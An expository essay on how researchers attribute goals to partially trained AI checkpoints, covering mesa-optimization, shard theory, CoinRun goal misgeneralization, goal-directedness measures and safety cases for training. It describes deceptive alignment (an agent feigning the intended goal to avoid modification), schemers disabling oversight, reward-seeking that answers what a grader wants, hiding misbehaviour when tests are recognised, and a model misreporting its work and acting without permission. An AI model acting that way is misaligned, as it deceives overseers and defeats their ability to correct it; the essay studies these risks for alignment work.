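A spam filter can work well without trying to achieve anything. A network that plays a game or carries out a long task is harder to describe without mentioning goals, because it acts many times and seems to steer towards an outcome. But there is more than one way to identify that outcome, and these can give different answers for a checkpoint from the middle of training.

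### Three ways to identify a goal

The simplest way to look for a goal in a partially trained system is to ask what people are training it to do. In *Risks from Learned Optimization*, Hubinger and colleagues call this the system's "purpose" and distinguish it from a goal. A bottle cap, for example, has the purpose of keeping water in the bottle but has no goal.

Hubinger and colleagues hold that a system has a goal of its own only if it internally searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well by an objective it explicitly represents. They call a trained network that does this a mesa-optimizer, and its objective a mesa-objective. They use "mesa" as the opposite of "meta" because the network is an optimizer one level below the training procedure. An image classifier generally doesn't run such a search, however accurate it is. TreeQN does, because its designers built planning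 into it, and training might also produce a search that nobody designed.

Goals can also be attributed to a system on the basis of its behaviour alone. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that a system has whatever beliefs and desires we need to attribute to it to predict its behaviour reliably, assuming that it acts rationally. He called this method of prediction the intentional stance. One of his examples was a chess program that seemed to want to get its queen out early, although no part of it contained that rule. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* calls this tradition interpretationism and contrasts it with representationalism, which requires suitable internal representations. Under interpretationism, whether a language model has a goal depends on whether its outputs are stable enough that pursuing a goal best explains them.

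Suppose engineers train a warehouse robot to take parcels to the loading bay, which has a blue floor. At one checkpoint, the robot's network contains a simple planner that picks the route it predicts will end nearest to a blue floor. But the planner's predictions are still poor, so the robot nearly always ends up at the charging station. The robot's goal is to deliver parcels if we go by its training, but to reach a blue floor if we go by its internal objective. Someone who only wanted to predict its movements would do best to assume that it is heading for the charging station.

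An interpretationist could reply that the robot wants to reach a blue floor and has false beliefs about the routes. That is possible, but the robot's behaviour at this checkpoint fits the simpler explanation just as well. More training would probably improve the predictions and make the robot's behaviour match its internal objective, but that objective might still not match the task of delivering parcels.

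### Why parts and rewards don't settle the goal

We may know a component's function without knowing the system's goal. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. The function of one of its components might be to detect red things. That component would be equally useful to an agent that seeks red things and to one that seeks doors and uses redness as a clue. The two agents would behave differently only in a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors.

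The training objective doesn't settle the goal either. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts and receives a number called a reward, and training makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. In one simple method, each weight w changes by

ηG × ∂(log π)/∂w,

where π is the probability that the network gave to the action it took, G is the reward that followed, and η is again the step size.

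Suppose a network has a single weight w and moves right with probability 1/(1 + e^(−w)). At w = 0, this probability is 50%. The network moves right, reaches a coin and receives a reward of 10. If the learning rate η is 0.1, w rises to 0.5 and the probability of moving right rises to 62%. The reward determines the size of the change, but the network still contains nothing that represents the reward or the coin.

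Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) makes a more general argument of this kind. Suppose people train a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens whatever led it to do so, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. If the robot later learns about the button, it could press the button itself, but training has never strengthened any tendency to seek button presses. Turner therefore doesn't expect reward to be the robot's main goal. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" only if it would reliably choose reward over the completed task when it could have only one.

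One objection is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner replies that it selects just as strongly for anything that always goes with reward, such as reaching something red in the mazes with red doors.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, made a better objection in the comments on Turner's essay. If a system understands the world well, choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded will tend to earn more reward than trying to complete the task, so gradient descent should come to favour the first policy. Steve Byrnes answered that completing the task and getting the reward may coincide in an agent's first examples. The agent might then come to want the completed task, the reward or both, and it's hard to predict which. An agent that already wanted the completed task and understood its situation might also avoid experiences that would change what it wants.

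In 2023 Turner added a note limiting his essay to methods like the one above, which adjust the agent's choices directly without using a model of its environment. Even these methods might sometimes produce a reward optimizer. *When is reward ever the optimization target* discusses an agent that learns to change its choice after five failures in a row. This could be a habit, or the network might have learned to estimate the chance that the best choice has switched, and to change when five failures make that likely enough to be worthwhile. In the second case, it would be calculating how to get more reward, even though the training rule doesn't model the environment.

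In *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner withdrew his argument that agents can't learn to seek reward early in training because they don't yet know about it. Language models have already read about rewards before reinforcement learning begins. He now thinks reward optimization is more likely than he did in 2022, but he still doesn't expect it to arise by default. He cites an experiment in which Anthropic gradually encouraged a Claude model to tamper with its own reward function. The model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

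The original argument still holds after this change, because it concerns only what follows from the training objective alone. An agent trained with rewards may or may not come to seek them, and we have to examine the agent to find out.

### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known experiment on this problem used CoinRun, a simple video game. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents that started at the left of each level and had to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. Reaching the coin ended the level and earned a reward of 10, the only reward available. A program generated 100,000 levels with varied layouts but always put the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

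After the agents had trained for 200 million steps, the researchers tested them in levels where the coin was somewhere else. The agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, because the agents' skills carried over to the new levels while the goal they appeared to pursue was not the intended one. An agent that got stuck or ran into enemies would have shown a failure of capability instead. The pattern held across training runs with different random starting points.

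An agent can also pick up a coin by accident on its way to the end. In a later study, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent used to judge how often this happens by accident. The researchers thought the small difference might come from the standard agent avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends better, since it ran past coins without seeking them out.

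The original agents might have learned to reach the end, to move right, or to head for the wall. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept moving right.

The agent's training also involved a critic, a part that estimates how much reward to expect. The reward was for the coin, but the critic's estimates were highest when the agent was touching the wall, and the agent moved right. The agent doesn't use these estimates to choose its actions, so they aren't a mesa-objective, but parts of one trained system can favour different outcomes.

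On the original training levels, the rewards did not distinguish "reach the coin" from "reach the end". Suppose another engineer wanted an agent to reach the spot where the coin always stood, and gave a reward of 10 for that. With the same random choices, every update would have been the same, so the two engineers would have trained identical networks for different purposes.

The agent's behaviour on those levels can't separate the goals either. If R is a possible goal and τ is the path that the agent took, then

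P(R | τ) ∝ P(τ | R) × P(R).

When two goals make the same path equally likely, seeing an agent take that path doesn't change their relative probability. Langosco and colleagues use this reasoning in their formal definition of goal misgeneralization. They first ask whether an agent pursuing *some* goal would be more likely to take the observed path than a device following fixed rules. In artificial tests on a 20-by-20 grid, their method gave paths that always led to the goal's old location a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent. It gave random wandering that ended only when it ran into a memorised route a probability of 0.07. The method can show that a system is steering towards a place without showing why it does so.

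Levels with a moved coin can distinguish between the candidates. An agent that jumps over the coin and reaches the end earns nothing from the first engineer and 10 from the second. For the network with one weight, the first reward produces no change at the first step, while the second produces a rise of 0.5. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents became much better at seeking it, and more variation helped further. Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of a level could find coins anywhere in new levels.

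Varied training examples can distinguish between two goals only if the goals call for different behaviour in some of those examples. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When the researchers then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The line's position had varied throughout training, but the line had always been both yellow and diagonal.

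A network can have a determinate goal even if its training data didn't determine one. The training data for the original CoinRun agents left their goal open, but the agents behaved consistently when the coin was moved, presumably because moving right was easier to learn than recognising the coin.

### Is there a hidden goal?

Suppose engineers hold back all the levels with a moved coin until the last part of training, and keep a checkpoint from just before that. Is this checkpoint's goal to reach the coin or the end of the level?

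Hubinger and colleagues would say that a checkpoint has a determinate goal if it is a mesa-optimizer, because a mesa-objective depends entirely on the network's internal workings. The goal would be determinate even if we couldn't tell what it was.

Their best argument is that two systems can behave the same way during training for different reasons, and that the difference matters later. They describe an agent on a small grid, where training is meant to make it go to corner A but it wants to reach corner B as often as possible. It will play five rounds, and training can change it only after the first and second. If it goes to B in the first round, training will replace its objective, and it will reach B only once. If it goes to A in the first two rounds, it will keep its objective and can reach B in the other three. An agent that knew all this would go to A in the first two rounds, just as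 an agent that wanted to reach A would.

This hypothetical behaviour is called deceptive alignment. If such an agent put its own objective completely aside during training, the objective might "crystallize", because it would have almost no effect on what the agent did and training would therefore do little to change it. An interpretationist who had seen only the first two rounds would attribute the wrong goal to the agent.

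The behavioral selection model, which Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris published in 2025, also depends on differences that behaviour in training doesn't reveal. It considers "cognitive patterns", the computations that drive an AI system's actions, and asks which of them would act during training in ways that most increase their own influence after training. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up by one of its authors, describes three kinds:

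- Fitness-seekers want influence after training for its own sake, or want something closely tied to it, such as reward.
- Schemers want that influence as a means to some other long-term end.
- Kludges pursue a collection of things that worked in training, such as flattering the user or writing the expected test answers directly into a program.

The most successful versions of all three would behave alike in training. After training, a schemer might try to disable human oversight, while a kludge probably wouldn't be able to pursue such an unfamiliar strategy. It therefore matters which pattern a system has. The difference also gives a reason to believe that there is a fact about which one it has, even if its behavior in training doesn't reveal it, since something about the system must explain how it behaves later.

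General considerations may not reveal which goal the system has. Reward-seeking is a natural guess because it is simple and leads to successful behaviour without unnecessary reasoning, but Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* points out that the same is true of several other goals close to reward. Anyone who believes the system has a hidden goal will say that this leaves us uncertain which one it is.

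The goal might also change during training. Hubinger and colleagues expect that a mesa-optimizer may start with a substitute for the intended goal, because the intended goal needs more supporting parts. Gradient descent tends not to build a part until the parts it depends on are in place, as happens with an induction circuit. A checkpoint could therefore have a determinate goal different from the finished system's.

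This reading is weaker for systems that don't search. The CoinRun agents may have reacted to what was on the screen without comparing plans, and Langosco and colleagues say that their work doesn't demonstrate mesa-optimization. Such an agent may have no explicit objective for researchers to find. Even for systems that do search, Hubinger and colleagues only assume that search makes a coherent objective likely, and they aren't sure that search is either necessary or sufficient for one.

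Half-formed planners also create borderline cases. Suppose a planner affects 2% of a network's choices at one checkpoint and 95% at a later one. It may be vague whether the system has a goal at the checkpoints in between, even if it is clear which outcome the planner optimises for.

### Could the answer not exist yet?

Some people may think there is no fact about which goal a system has until something makes it treat the candidate goals differently. Dennett's view allows this, because he accepted that two interpretations of the same person could both work, and could even predict different future behaviour, without any deeper fact making one of them correct.

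Human preferences make this plausible. Suppose a woman has always used the shop that is both the nearest and the cheapest. When a cheaper shop opens further away, she thinks it over and decides that price matters more to her. It isn't obvious that she already cared more about price, because she had never needed to choose between price and distance.

One objection is that her decision revealed a preference she already had, because she was already disposed to make it. But being disposed to acquire a preference is different from having it. Someone who would love chess if they learned it doesn't love chess yet. The objection is more persuasive if she would have reached the same decision however the choice came up, and less persuasive if thinking about the bus fare first would have changed her decision.

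A similar test would help with a checkpoint. Suppose engineers continued training from it 100 times on data that didn't favour either goal, changing only the order of the examples. If half the resulting agents sought the coin and half went to the end, the checkpoint's goal was probably not yet determinate. A frozen agent that already runs past coins has a largely settled goal. The actual CoinRun agents also learned much the same behaviour in separate runs, which is evidence against their goals being indeterminate.

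The reading is more plausible for language models, which can reason about what to do when two aims conflict. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* concedes that the model leaves out reflection and deliberation, which might be the main cause of AI motivations. It also predicts that those motivations will change while a system is in use, especially if systems gain better memory and more ways to learn from one another. A system could still have a goal before then. But if its reflection could reasonably go either way, perhaps no earlier fact about the system makes one outcome its real goal.

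On this reading, the checkpoint's goal is indeterminate, as the content of a frog's signal may be. As with the spam filter, a stronger tendency wouldn't settle which goal the checkpoint has. Training on levels where the coin has been moved would settle this only for later checkpoints.

### A bundle of tendencies

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner developed a third reading, called shard theory. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) explains their view of how people's values form. If someone feels rewarded when a friend smiles, the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to tell a joke. Over time, this produces a shard, which is an influence on decisions that becomes active in certain situations. *Shard Theory* also applies the idea to artificial networks, where a shard is a computation that training has reinforced and that steers behaviour in some contexts.

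On this view, a half-trained system may have many tendencies and no single goal. In reply to Christiano, Turner wrote that policies early and midway through training "consist of contextually activated heuristics of varying sophistication". He contrasted this with reasoning about one clear objective in every situation. This reading also fits best with how training works, because each update strengthens what helped in particular circumstances without requiring consistency across all of them.

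*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) provides some evidence. The network it examined sometimes went to a piece of cheese and sometimes to the top right-hand corner of the maze, where the cheese had been in training. Always guessing that the network would reach the cheese would have been right 71.4% of the time. A statistical model using three features of the maze was right 82.4% of the time, making over a third fewer errors. The study concludes that the network has goals that depend on context.

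One could still describe this as a single goal that takes account of distance. Suppose an agent values the cheese at 10 and the corner at 6, and each step needed to reach something reduces its value by 10%. If the corner is 10 steps away, it is worth about 2.1. The agent goes to the cheese if it is 5 steps away, where it is worth about 5.9. If the cheese is 20 steps away, it is worth about 1.2, so the agent goes to the corner. This agent would seem to change goals while following one rule.

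One result of the experiment counts against that explanation. The straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict the network's choice even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps to it. An agent weighing the effort of reaching the cheese should respond only to the number of steps, because it can't walk through walls. The result makes more sense if seeing cheese nearby triggers a tendency to approach it.

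We could always turn a bundle into a single goal by adding more elaborate rules, but at some point the goal stops being informative. Hubinger and colleagues note that even a bottle cap perfectly achieves the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. A goal is useful for prediction only if it lets us work out what a system will do in situations we haven't built into the goal.

Shard theory makes having a goal a matter of degree. A tendency comes closer to being a goal of the whole system as it becomes stronger and is active in more situations. It may be vague how strong and widespread it must be to count as a goal. A comment on Turner's 2025 essay describes OpenAI's o3 model in roughly this way. The commenter thinks o3 comes closer than earlier models to wanting to "solve the task", but perhaps only in certain kinds of coding work.

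Recent evidence from checkpoints also suggests a gradual change. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, studied several checkpoints from an o3 training run without safety training. They changed what copies of the model believed about the grader, the system that assigns rewards, and measured how much the copies' behaviour followed those beliefs. In tests of coding style, the effect tended to grow from early to late checkpoints, even when users or the developer supposedly wanted the opposite. Comparisons that didn't involve the grader showed much less change.

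They also give an example of the same behaviour in which a user asked a late checkpoint for a random odd number, but the request included a stray note implying that the grader rewarded even numbers. The model worked out what the grader seemed to reward and answered "4".

The growing effect fits the idea that reward-seeking comes in degrees, but it doesn't rule out a hidden goal. The average can rise because the tendency becomes stronger on every kind of task or because it spreads to new kinds of task. Højmark and colleagues' definition also covers both a model that seeks the grader's approval for its own sake and one that seeks it to protect some other goal. Even if a checkpoint always did what it thought the grader wanted, we wouldn't know which kind it was.

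## What can a single checkpoint show about a system's goals?

A checkpoint is convenient to study because researchers can run it thousands of times from the same state, record its internal activity, and alter that activity to see what happens. None of this changes the weights, so every test is of the same system. Inferring goals from the results is harder, because a "goal" may be an objective that the network represents internally or just an outcome that predicts its behaviour well.

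### Finding a plan inside the network

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans inside an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. A careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so it helps to think ahead. The agent was "model-free", meaning its designers gave it no explicit model for predicting what its actions would do, so it must have learned any planning it did.

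Bush and colleagues counted the agent as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them. They guessed that, for each square, the agent would track the direction from which it would next step onto the square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Each could be one of the four directions or "never".

To test this guess, they trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict something from a network's activity. In each of the agent's three layers, 32 numbers describe the activity at each square. For each of the five values, a probe multiplies these numbers by a set of 32 weights and adds up the results. It then picks the value with the highest total. These probes did far better than similar probes that were given only the board, so they were not predicting the agent's moves from the positions of the boxes alone.

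The predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn on the board, and the routes changed as the agent computed. In some levels the agent first represented a short, blocked route and then replaced it with a longer one that worked. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before acting, the probes' predictions of its later moves became more accurate during the pause, as one would expect if the agent was improving a plan.

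A probe can extract information that the agent never uses, so Bush and colleagues also changed the activity at a square by adding a probe's weights for one value to it. For example, suppose the activity were two numbers instead of 32, (1, 3), and the probe's weights were (2, 0) for "left" and (0, 1) for "never". "Left" scores 2 and "never" scores 3. Adding the weights for "left" changes the activity to (3, 3), so "left" now scores 6 and "never" still scores 3. If the agent uses this activity to plan, it should start to act as though it intended to go left.

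The researchers built 200 levels with a short and a long walking route, and 200 with a short and a long route for pushing a box. The agent normally took the short route. They altered its activity to favour the long one, and counted a success only if the agent then solved the level by that route. They succeeded in 90% to 99% of walking cases, depending on the layer, compared with 28% to 34% when they used the weights of untrained probes. For box routes, they succeeded in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32%.

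Training lasted 250 million moves, and the researchers saved a checkpoint every million moves for the first 50 million. At each checkpoint, they measured how well the probes worked and how many more of 1,000 levels the agent could solve if it first stood still for five steps. The two measures were strongly correlated. The pause helped reliably only once the agent's representations of its future moves were well developed, which happened within this first fifth of training.

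This is strong evidence that the finished agent plans. The evidence about the early checkpoints is weaker, because many things improve together during training and the researchers intervened only on the finished agent. A poor probe score at an early checkpoint is also hard to interpret, since the agent might be planning with concepts they didn't think to look for. They had a good idea of where to look because Sokoban takes place on a grid and each push has mostly local effects. Report writing has no such grid from which to guess what a language model's plan would consist of.

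The planning agent's goal is less clear. Bush and colleagues found plans and signs of a search, but not the explicit objective that Hubinger and colleagues require. The agent might value having boxes on targets, or it might value finishing the level and treat the boxes as a means. Their interventions can't settle this, because they changed how the agent planned to reach an outcome, not the outcome itself. To settle it, researchers would have to find what makes the agent prefer one plan to another, change it, and see whether the agent then planned for a different outcome.

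The interventions support the weaker claim that the agent steers towards getting boxes onto targets. After the researchers diverted it onto a worse route, it usually still got every box to a target. It also formed plans in unfamiliar levels with extra boxes and targets, or with walls that appeared and disappeared. When we say that a system steers towards an outcome, much of what we mean is that it reaches that outcome by different means when circumstances change.

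### Putting a number on behaviour

Behaviour may provide evidence of a network's goals even when nobody knows what to look for inside it. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's view of goals into a measurement. This measurement, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better a system's behaviour can be predicted by assuming that it pursues an outcome than by assuming that it acts at random.

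Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor, with cheese at the left or right end. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. Give the outcome a value of 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. Now imagine a range of model mice that pursue the cheese with different success, each behaving as randomly as its level of success allows. ("Entropy" is a measure of this randomness.) A model mouse goes towards the cheese with probability

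e^β / (e^β + e^(−β)),

where β is how strongly the cheese attracts it. At β = 0 the probability is 50%, and at β = 0.69 it is 80%, which matches the real mouse.

To score a model's predictions, we take the logarithm of the probability it gave to each actual move and average the results. For the matching model, this is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or −0.50. A model that tosses a coin scores ln 0.5, or −0.69. The difference of 0.19 is the mouse's MEG. In general, for a choice between n options,

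MEG = max over β of the average of [ln p_β(action) − ln(1/n)].

A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. For a series of choices, the method adds up the scores and accounts for later consequences.

Suppose three successive checkpoints of a trained mouse go towards the cheese 60%, 80% and 95% of the time, which gives them scores of 0.02, 0.19 and 0.49. The increase could mean that the later checkpoints have a stronger goal of reaching the cheese, or that they are better at locating it. For the same reason, a low score doesn't show that a checkpoint has no goal. The warehouse robot's planner aims for a blue floor, but the robot would score low on that goal because the planner makes poor predictions.

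The score also depends on the situations in which researchers measure it. In a simplified version of the CoinRun problem, an agent goes left or right and the coin is always on the right. If the agent goes right 80% of the time, it scores 0.19 both for getting the coin and for going right. If the coin is instead on the left in half the trials and the agent still goes right 80% of the time, its score for going right stays at 0.19, but its score for getting the coin falls to zero. This is because it now gets the coin half the time, and no value of β predicts that better than chance.

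MacDermott and colleagues point out that two almost identical systems can have very different MEG scores if one different choice at the start leads them into different parts of their environment. A jump in MEG between neighbouring checkpoints might therefore come from a tiny change in the network. And because β can be negative, a mouse that *avoids* the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19, so anyone reporting the score also has to state whether the mouse seeks or avoids the cheese.

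The researchers tested the measure on agents in a small grid with a goal in one corner and a cliff along one edge. The score fell as they made more of the agent's actions random. It also fell when they enlarged the goal region from one square to four, although the agent still behaved optimally. Many kinds of behaviour would reach an easy goal, so reaching one is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to.

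In these tests the researchers knew which outcome to measure. They also used a version that searches a large class of possible goals for the one that best predicts the behaviour. This version still gave high scores when the goal region grew, because the agent always headed for the nearest squares in the region and the search found a goal limited to those squares that predicted its moves well. That goal was narrower than the one the agent's designers had specified. This version seems better suited to a checkpoint whose goal nobody knows, but it gives only a lower bound because the search may miss the best candidate.

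To measure a language model's goal-directedness, researchers must choose which outcomes to include. Any system that always responds to the same input in the same way gets the maximum score for producing its own actions, so MacDermott and colleagues think measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would be uninformative. Researchers would need to choose some effect of the text, such as whether a reader changes their mind. They would also need to see what happens when other policies act in the same setting, since records of the model's past behaviour are not enough. If they leave out the outcome that the model is steering towards, the score may be low. MacDermott and colleagues therefore do not treat a low score as evidence that the system has no goal.

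### Tests that a model recognises

Behavioural tests are less informative if the system recognises that it is being tested. In September 2025, Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI reported that the rate of such recognition, called evaluation awareness, had risen from 2% to 20.6% over an experimental OpenAI training run.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it takes to be real, and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognised 2% of its tests, researchers would observe misbehaviour in 9.8% of them. If it recognised 20.6%, they would observe misbehaviour in 7.9%. Misbehaviour would seem to have fallen by about a fifth, although the model's behaviour in real situations had not changed. The distortion would be larger if the model were especially good at recognising the tests in which it would otherwise misbehave.

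But a model whose goal is to complete its task properly can notice a test just as easily as one whose goal is to conceal something, so awareness of a test doesn't identify the goal. If researchers count how often the model's written reasoning mentions a test, the rate may also rise because the model has become more explicit. The two figures do show a trend, which neither checkpoint could have shown alone. Højmark and colleagues found that, in a different kind of test, later checkpoints also responded more to their beliefs about the grader. If both tendencies are common, behaviour becomes a worse guide to goals later in training, when developers most want to rely on it.

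An earlier checkpoint may be easier to test honestly, but it may not yet have the goal that the later one will have.

### When misbehaviour spreads

Research on emergent misalignment shows that a reassuring result from one checkpoint can quickly become out of date as training continues. Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears when someone fine-tunes a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested whether it develops along with the narrow skill by saving checkpoints every few steps of a 40-step fine-tuning run and measuring both how well the model had learned to write insecure code and how it scored on alignment tests.

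On average, the models that became misaligned had acquired 93% of the narrow skill before the broader misbehaviour appeared. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, the last checkpoint without emergent misalignment came at step 8, when the model had learned 93.3% of the skill. In a second run with a different random seed, it had learned the whole skill by step 8. For Qwen3-235B, the last checkpoint without emergent misalignment came at step 24. In five of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, the researchers could have avoided it completely by choosing an earlier checkpoint that had at least 90% of the skill.

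An engineer who tested the step-8 checkpoint would have correctly found that the model wrote insecure code but otherwise behaved acceptably. That finding would have been a poor basis for predicting how the model would behave after another 32 training steps on the same data.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) looked in the network's representations for a sudden change that would consistently warn of the start of emergent misalignment, and did not find a reproducible one. It also found the phenomenon to be fragile. A few examples of good behaviour at first seemed to undo the misalignment almost at once, but much of that effect came from differences in the length of the training responses. When the researchers evened out the lengths while keeping the meaning, they could again push the models back and forth between misalignment and good behaviour. The paper concludes that the behaviour may partly reflect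 surface features of the training data and the tests instead of a stable change in the model.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported broad misbehaviour in another setting, after models learned reward hacking, earning reward by exploiting flaws in a task instead of doing it as intended. This case is more hopeful for anyone judging a checkpoint, because developers can look for reward hacking directly. Finding it would give them reason to expect broader misbehaviour, but it wouldn't show what the system's goals were.

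Even stable, broad misbehaviour might not reflect a goal. A model that gives dangerous medical advice, praises tyrants and writes insecure code may have a trait, such as callousness, or may be playing a persona that would act this way. A rude waiter can offend many customers without trying to drive them away. To attribute a goal to the model, we would need to know which outcome all this behaviour serves.

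We could test this by making the trait and the supposed goal conflict. Suppose we suspect that a model has the goal of harming its users. In a long task, it could do more harm by first giving good advice to gain the user's trust. A model with that goal and enough foresight should therefore sometimes be helpful, while a model with only a malicious persona would probably keep saying malicious things and lose the user's trust. But if the model failed to plan ahead, we couldn't be sure whether it lacked the goal or the foresight.

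Playing a persona may also amount to having a goal. If a model with access to tools consistently plays an ambitious character and overcomes obstacles to get what the character wants, its behaviour steers towards that outcome whether or not we call it a goal. An interpretationist would say the system has the goal, at least while it is playing that character. Shard theorists would probably agree, since they expect tendencies to be active in some contexts and not others. Someone who requires an internal objective would still want to know whether the network evaluates plans by whether they would get the character what it wants, or only predicts what the character would do next.

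### Why developers now judge unfinished models

According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, developers' policies typically already provide for evaluations during training and before and after deployment. These evaluations try to bring out everything a model *can* do. Events in 2026 made it more urgent to also know what unfinished models are inclined to do.

In July of that year, OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it would delay its largest planned run while it gathered "more evidence of alignment". OpenAI planned to get some of that evidence from smaller training runs, whose models might not develop in the same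 way as the large one.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argued that "structured safety documentation" should be required before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and admits that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

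A safety case for training has to cover more than a safety case for deployment, which describes roughly the system that people will use. A training case starts from a checkpoint that the next update will replace, so it also has to cover systems that don't exist yet.

OpenAI's guidelines address several problems with behavioural evidence. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that they recommend tracking whether models recognise tests and setting thresholds at which test recognition blocks further progress. They also recommend that automated graders not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, since a model rewarded for reasoning that looks good might learn to hide what it intends. Developers should use checkpoints from frontier runs to attack the sandboxes that contain the models, after analysing whether that is safe. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿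 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers should review each safety case, and any one of them should be able to veto the run. Because a checkpoint can still have influence after it is no longer in use, developers should also be able to trace where a misaligned model's output has gone, for example if they used it to generate training data or grade other models.

Sandboxes limit what a model can do whatever its goal is, for example by cutting the training cluster off from the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company relies more on containment and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment, and more on alignment once the model has wider access. A developer who can't identify a checkpoint's goals can still have good reasons to think the next stage of training is safe, as long as the model isn't able to break out of containment.

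Outside assessors began to examine checkpoints in November 2026, when OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the four claims that Apollo will assess:

- Training did not incentivise subversion.
- Strong evaluations and attempts to provoke the models do not elicit subversion.
- The models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
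- Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

The first of these claims is about the history of training. It could be true of a model that accidentally acquired a goal of subverting its developers, and false of one that was rewarded for subversion a few times without coming to seek it. The second and third are about behaviour in two ranges of situations, and the last is about whether observers would notice. None of the claims is directly about whether the models have such a goal, but together they could make a hidden one unlikely. This seems a sensible way to divide the problem, because assessors can investigate each claim without first agreeing on what a goal is.

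Developers also need to decide when to carry out these reviews. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that by December 2026 OpenAI's leaders were proposing that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a set level of capability. They would base the levels mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the continuation of a text, along with other evaluations. Perplexity is closely related to the loss that language models reduce in their first stage of training, so it can indicate how far that training has progressed. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that it misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. It also doesn't measure which outcomes a system steers towards, so two checkpoints with the same perplexity could pursue quite different things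 after reinforcement learning.

### Wording a claim about one checkpoint

A careful claim about a system's goals specifies the checkpoint, the sense of "goal", the situations that the evidence covers, and what further training is likely to change. "The model wants to deceive its users" leaves out all four, which makes it a bad way to report almost any of this evidence.

A model's name may not be enough to identify the checkpoint. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after it did worse than its predecessor in internal tests. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes the Wall Street Journal's report that the model was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and sometimes went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI hoped to put the same base model through further reinforcement learning, so the test results apply to one set of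 weights and not to every later model built on that base. The results show tendencies towards dishonesty and overreach, but to call either tendency a goal, one would have to say which outcome it served.

What would count against a claim about a system's goal depends on the sense of "goal" being used. We can say that after 250 million moves of training, the Sokoban agent plans routes that put boxes on targets, and that changing those plans changes what it does. The evidence also supports saying that putting boxes on targets is the agent's goal in the behavioural sense. Calling it the agent's internal objective would go beyond what Bush and colleagues found.

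The range of situations should be specific enough that a reader can tell whether a new one falls outside it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a model for long tasks. During limited internal use, the company found failures that its pre-deployment evaluations had missed. It paused access and built new evaluations from what it had seen. The earlier tests may have been accurate about the situations they covered, but a model that works for a long time has more opportunities to do something unwanted.

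The number of tests matters even within a given range of situations. If a checkpoint never misbehaves in 300 independent tests, its true rate of misbehaviour in such situations could still be about 1%, since a system with that rate would pass all 300 about 5% of the time. Over 100,000 similar uses, a rate of 1% would mean about 1,000 incidents. "We observed no misbehaviour in 300 tests of this kind" is therefore a better report than "the model doesn't misbehave", and it is better still if it includes how often the model seemed to recognise that it was being tested.

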